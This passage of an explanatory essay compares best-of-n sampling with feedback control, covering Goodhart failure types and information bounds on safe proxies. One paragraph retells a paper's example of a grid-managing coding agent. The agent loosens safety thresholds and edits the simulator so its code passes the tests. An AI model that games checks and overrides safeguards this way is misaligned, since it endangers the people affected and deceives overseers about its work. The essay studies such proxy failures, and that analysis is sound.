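If quality rises and then falls as the mark increases, best-of-n has a single best value of n. Khalaf and colleagues use this in HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds that value from a sample of proxy and true scores. They state as a theorem that average quality has at most one turning point as n increases, for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. If drafts with marks in the top 1% are poor, except for those in the top millionth, which are excellent, average quality could rise, fall and rise again as n increases. Stopping at the first peak would then miss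 the second rise.

### A thermostat with a bad sensor

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads 3 degrees low, so that a room at 20 °C appears to be at 17 °C. With a disturbance $d$ and the $S$ and $T$ defined earlier, the room's true deviation from the target settles at

$$Sd+3T.$$

At a loop gain of 9, $T$ is 0.9 and the sensor's error makes the room 2.7 degrees too warm. At a gain of 99, the error makes it 2.97 degrees too warm, although disturbances have only a tenth of the effect they have at a gain of 9. In a cold spell that would lower the temperature by 10 degrees, the stronger controller gives the worse result, leaving the room 2.87 degrees too warm, compared with 1.7 degrees for the weaker one.

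Random errors lead to a different choice of gain. Let $D$ be the variance of the disturbance and $N$ the variance of the sensor's error, and assume the two are unrelated. If $T$ is constant, the variance of the room's temperature is

$$(1-T)^2D+T^2N.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives $(1-T)D=TN$, and so

$$T=\frac{D}{D+N}.$$

Touchette and Lloyd recommended applying this fraction of the indicated correction. It is the same fraction as $k$, with the disturbance in place of true quality and the sensor's error in place of the scorer's. Both are the fraction of a reading that we should expect to be real. When the variances are equal, this fraction corresponds to a loop gain of only 1.

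Ignoring this fraction does more harm in feedback control than in best-of-n selection. It doesn't change which letter the sampler sends, only makes the estimate of that letter's quality too high, but it makes a thermostat correct too much. If the sensor's errors have twice the standard deviation of the disturbances, full correction doubles the room's temperature swings, while best-of-16 with an equally noisy scorer still improves quality by 0.79 standard deviations.

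Real loops can do better than a constant $T$ if the errors and the disturbances have different frequencies. Weather changes slowly and electrical noise changes quickly, so an engineer can make $T$ close to 1 for slow changes and close to 0 for fast ones. This doesn't correct a sensor that always reads 3 degrees low, because the thermostat can't distinguish a constant error from a constant change in the weather.

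### Where the parallel ends

The thermostat's 3-degree sensor error can't by itself put the room more than 3 degrees off, as long as $T$ is at most 1. A sampler has no such limit, because it chooses among many drafts and favours those with the largest errors. When quality and error are equally variable, the error in the winner's mark averages 12.5 marks for sixteen drafts and 22.9 for a thousand, even though the scorer is equally accurate in both cases. With heavy-tailed errors, this average can grow much faster.

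The thermostat avoids the winner's curse only because it uses the one sensor it has. Suppose an installer tries sixteen thermostats and keeps the one whose own readings stay closest to 20 °C. A unit with its sensor stuck at 20 °C would be kept, even though it doesn't control the room's temperature. Choosing a controller by its measured performance is a form of selection, so it brings back the winner's curse.

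El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that repeatedly shows a user some content, asks whether they want more or less of a certain quality, and adjusts. The content also gradually changes the user's preferences. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm that differed in how strongly they adjusted, and scored each with a model that underestimated how easily the user's preferences shift. These proxy scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows how selecting a controller from many candidates can make an error about the feedback loop severe.

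A controller can also change the relationship between its sensor and its goal while it runs. Suppose a thermostat's sensor is near the heater and reads an extra 0.3 degrees for every degree the heater warms the room. In the 10-degree cold spell, a thermostat with a gain of 99 brings the reading to within 0.08 degrees of the target but leaves the room 2.4 degrees too cold. Checking the sensor beforehand in an unheated room would not have revealed this error, because the sensor is exact when the heater is off. Scoring drafts normally has no effect on how good they are, so best-of-n doesn't have this problem.

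### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure can separate it from the goal:

- **Regressional:** selection favours error as well as quality, as in the opening example.
- **Extremal:** selection moves into a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A scorer that learned from one-page letters that longer is better may choose a forty-page letter.
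- **Causal:** an intervention changes the relationship. Someone might choose a site for windmills by its wind speed, then build so many that they slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** someone else exploits the measure. A tenant who wants more heat might hold an ice pack against the thermostat's sensor.

Extremal failures can come from a model that is too simple or from a real change in how the system works. Causal failures also take several forms. For example, teaching students test technique can weaken the relationship between two tests because it changes something that affects both. A teacher who alters the grades changes the measure directly without affecting learning.

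These categories describe the causes of failures but don't predict how bad a failure will be. The power-law scorer fits the regressional definition because its errors follow the same distribution for every draft, yet strict selection with it removes nearly all of the gain. The same category also includes a harmless loss of half the gain.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, whereas causal failures require an intervention. This suggests that the first two are the main danger for samplers and that causal failures are the main danger for controllers. The difference matters because a controller, unlike a sampler, can't try an option and then go back. There are exceptions. Testing many rocket designs is selection, but debris from the tests could make later launches more dangerous. A thermostat is a controller, but it can suffer an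 extremal failure if the weather gets colder than its sensor can measure.

A thermostat has no true goal that differs from its proxy, since it only regulates a sensor reading. The scoring program likewise has no hidden goal of good writing. In both cases, the goal belongs to the person using the machine, so we need to know what that person wants before we can say that the machine has failed.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

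A proxy that works for a weak optimizer may need far more detail to be safe for a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward when an agent optimizes it fully with knowledge of its environment:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac1p\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big).$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ the proxy, and $V^\dagger$ the lowest average true reward that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best objective someone could choose without any information about what people want or how the environment works. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. $p$ is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that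 a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome.

Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001. The KL term is then about 4 bits, roughly the information needed to pick out safe outcomes. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The 4 bits are multiplied by a million because the agent may not be able to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough of them for at least one to be attainable in whatever environment the agent meets.

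The paper's example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid. The proxy used to score the agent counts outages and checks whether its code passes simulated tests. Most recorded outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Each loophole is easy to close once someone notices it, but according to the paper there are too many to list in advance. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to cause a blackout, because causing one takes competence.

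The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Real proxies generalize, so a scorer that recognizes one clear letter will usually recognize similar ones. A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups with equal rewards, and replaces $p$ with the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that this may help little, because similar outcomes may all be unattainable. But if the groups are broad and a capable agent can reliably reach one of them, the multiplier nearly disappears. For example, a heater that can bring a room to any of eight temperature bands has a $p$ of 1. The argument for a huge proxy therefore applies to complex environments where even capable agents can't reliably reach most kinds of outcome, and it is unclear how many real tasks are like that.

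The paper also proves a theorem it calls Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximizes the proxy reward times a number $\lambda$, minus the KL divergence from the best policies that use no information about the environment or the reward. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive $\lambda$ let the agent do better than those policies, provided they aren't all equally good in every case. The theorem doesn't give a way to find that proxy or $\lambda$, but it shows that a proxy too crude for full optimization can still be useful when optimized less strongly.

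### Which measures of strength predict the failures?

The KL divergence of best-of-16 is 1.835 nats whether the scorer is perfect or half the variance in its marks is error. The winner's percentile bits, which are based on its marks, don't change either. The win rate according to the scorer stays at 94%, but with the noisy scorer, a perfect judge would prefer the winner to a fresh draft only about 83% of the time if quality and error are normally distributed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* finds that best-of-n can overoptimize its proxy even when judged by true win rate, and proposes a variant that provably doesn't.

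The variance ratio, the fall in entropy and path KL don't take a thermostat's target into account, so a sensor that reads 3 degrees low barely affects them. For the thermostat that cancels the whole error each hour, the KL divergence at a single moment even rises slightly, from 1.81 to 1.85 nats, because the faulty sensor leaves the room further from its usual temperature. The average error from the true target would reveal the problem, but measuring it requires a second, accurate thermometer.

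Chi-squared divergence is a better indicator than KL divergence of the risk from heavy-tailed errors. The optimizer that raised the average mark by 17 with a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. For best-of-16 and errors with a standard deviation of 10 marks, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the previous section limits the average error in the winner's mark to 27 marks, compared with 12.5 in the normal case.

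*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that a closely related quantity also limits what any method can guarantee. Let $C$ be one plus the chi-squared divergence of some better policy from the baseline, and $\varepsilon^2$ the scorer's average squared error. For any method and any sufficiently large allowed value of $C$, there are cases where the method falls short of such a policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. In the paper's tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while a method that limits chi-squared divergence avoided the decline. But the divergence still does not measure a constant sensor error, which raises it for our thermostat only from 6.1 to 6.4.

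Mutual information between the measurement and the goal comes closest to predicting both machines' losses from random error. If everything is normally distributed and the measurement supplies $I$ bits, then

$$k=T=1-2^{-2I}.$$

If the measurement supplies half a bit of information about the true value, best-of-16 achieves 71% of the gain it would have with a perfect scorer, and the thermostat can reduce the standard deviation of the temperature to 71% of its uncontrolled value. But the amount of information measures the quality of the scorer or sensor, not the strength of the optimizer. It also doesn't reflect constant errors, since a sensor that always reads 3 degrees low supplies as much information as an exact one.

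Mutual information can also rank two scorers in the wrong order. The scorer with power-law errors supplies about 6.0 bits about a draft's quality, and the one with exponential errors supplies 4.7. Yet under strict selection, the power-law scorer picks drafts little better than random ones, while the exponential scorer still picks drafts with an average quality of 98.5.
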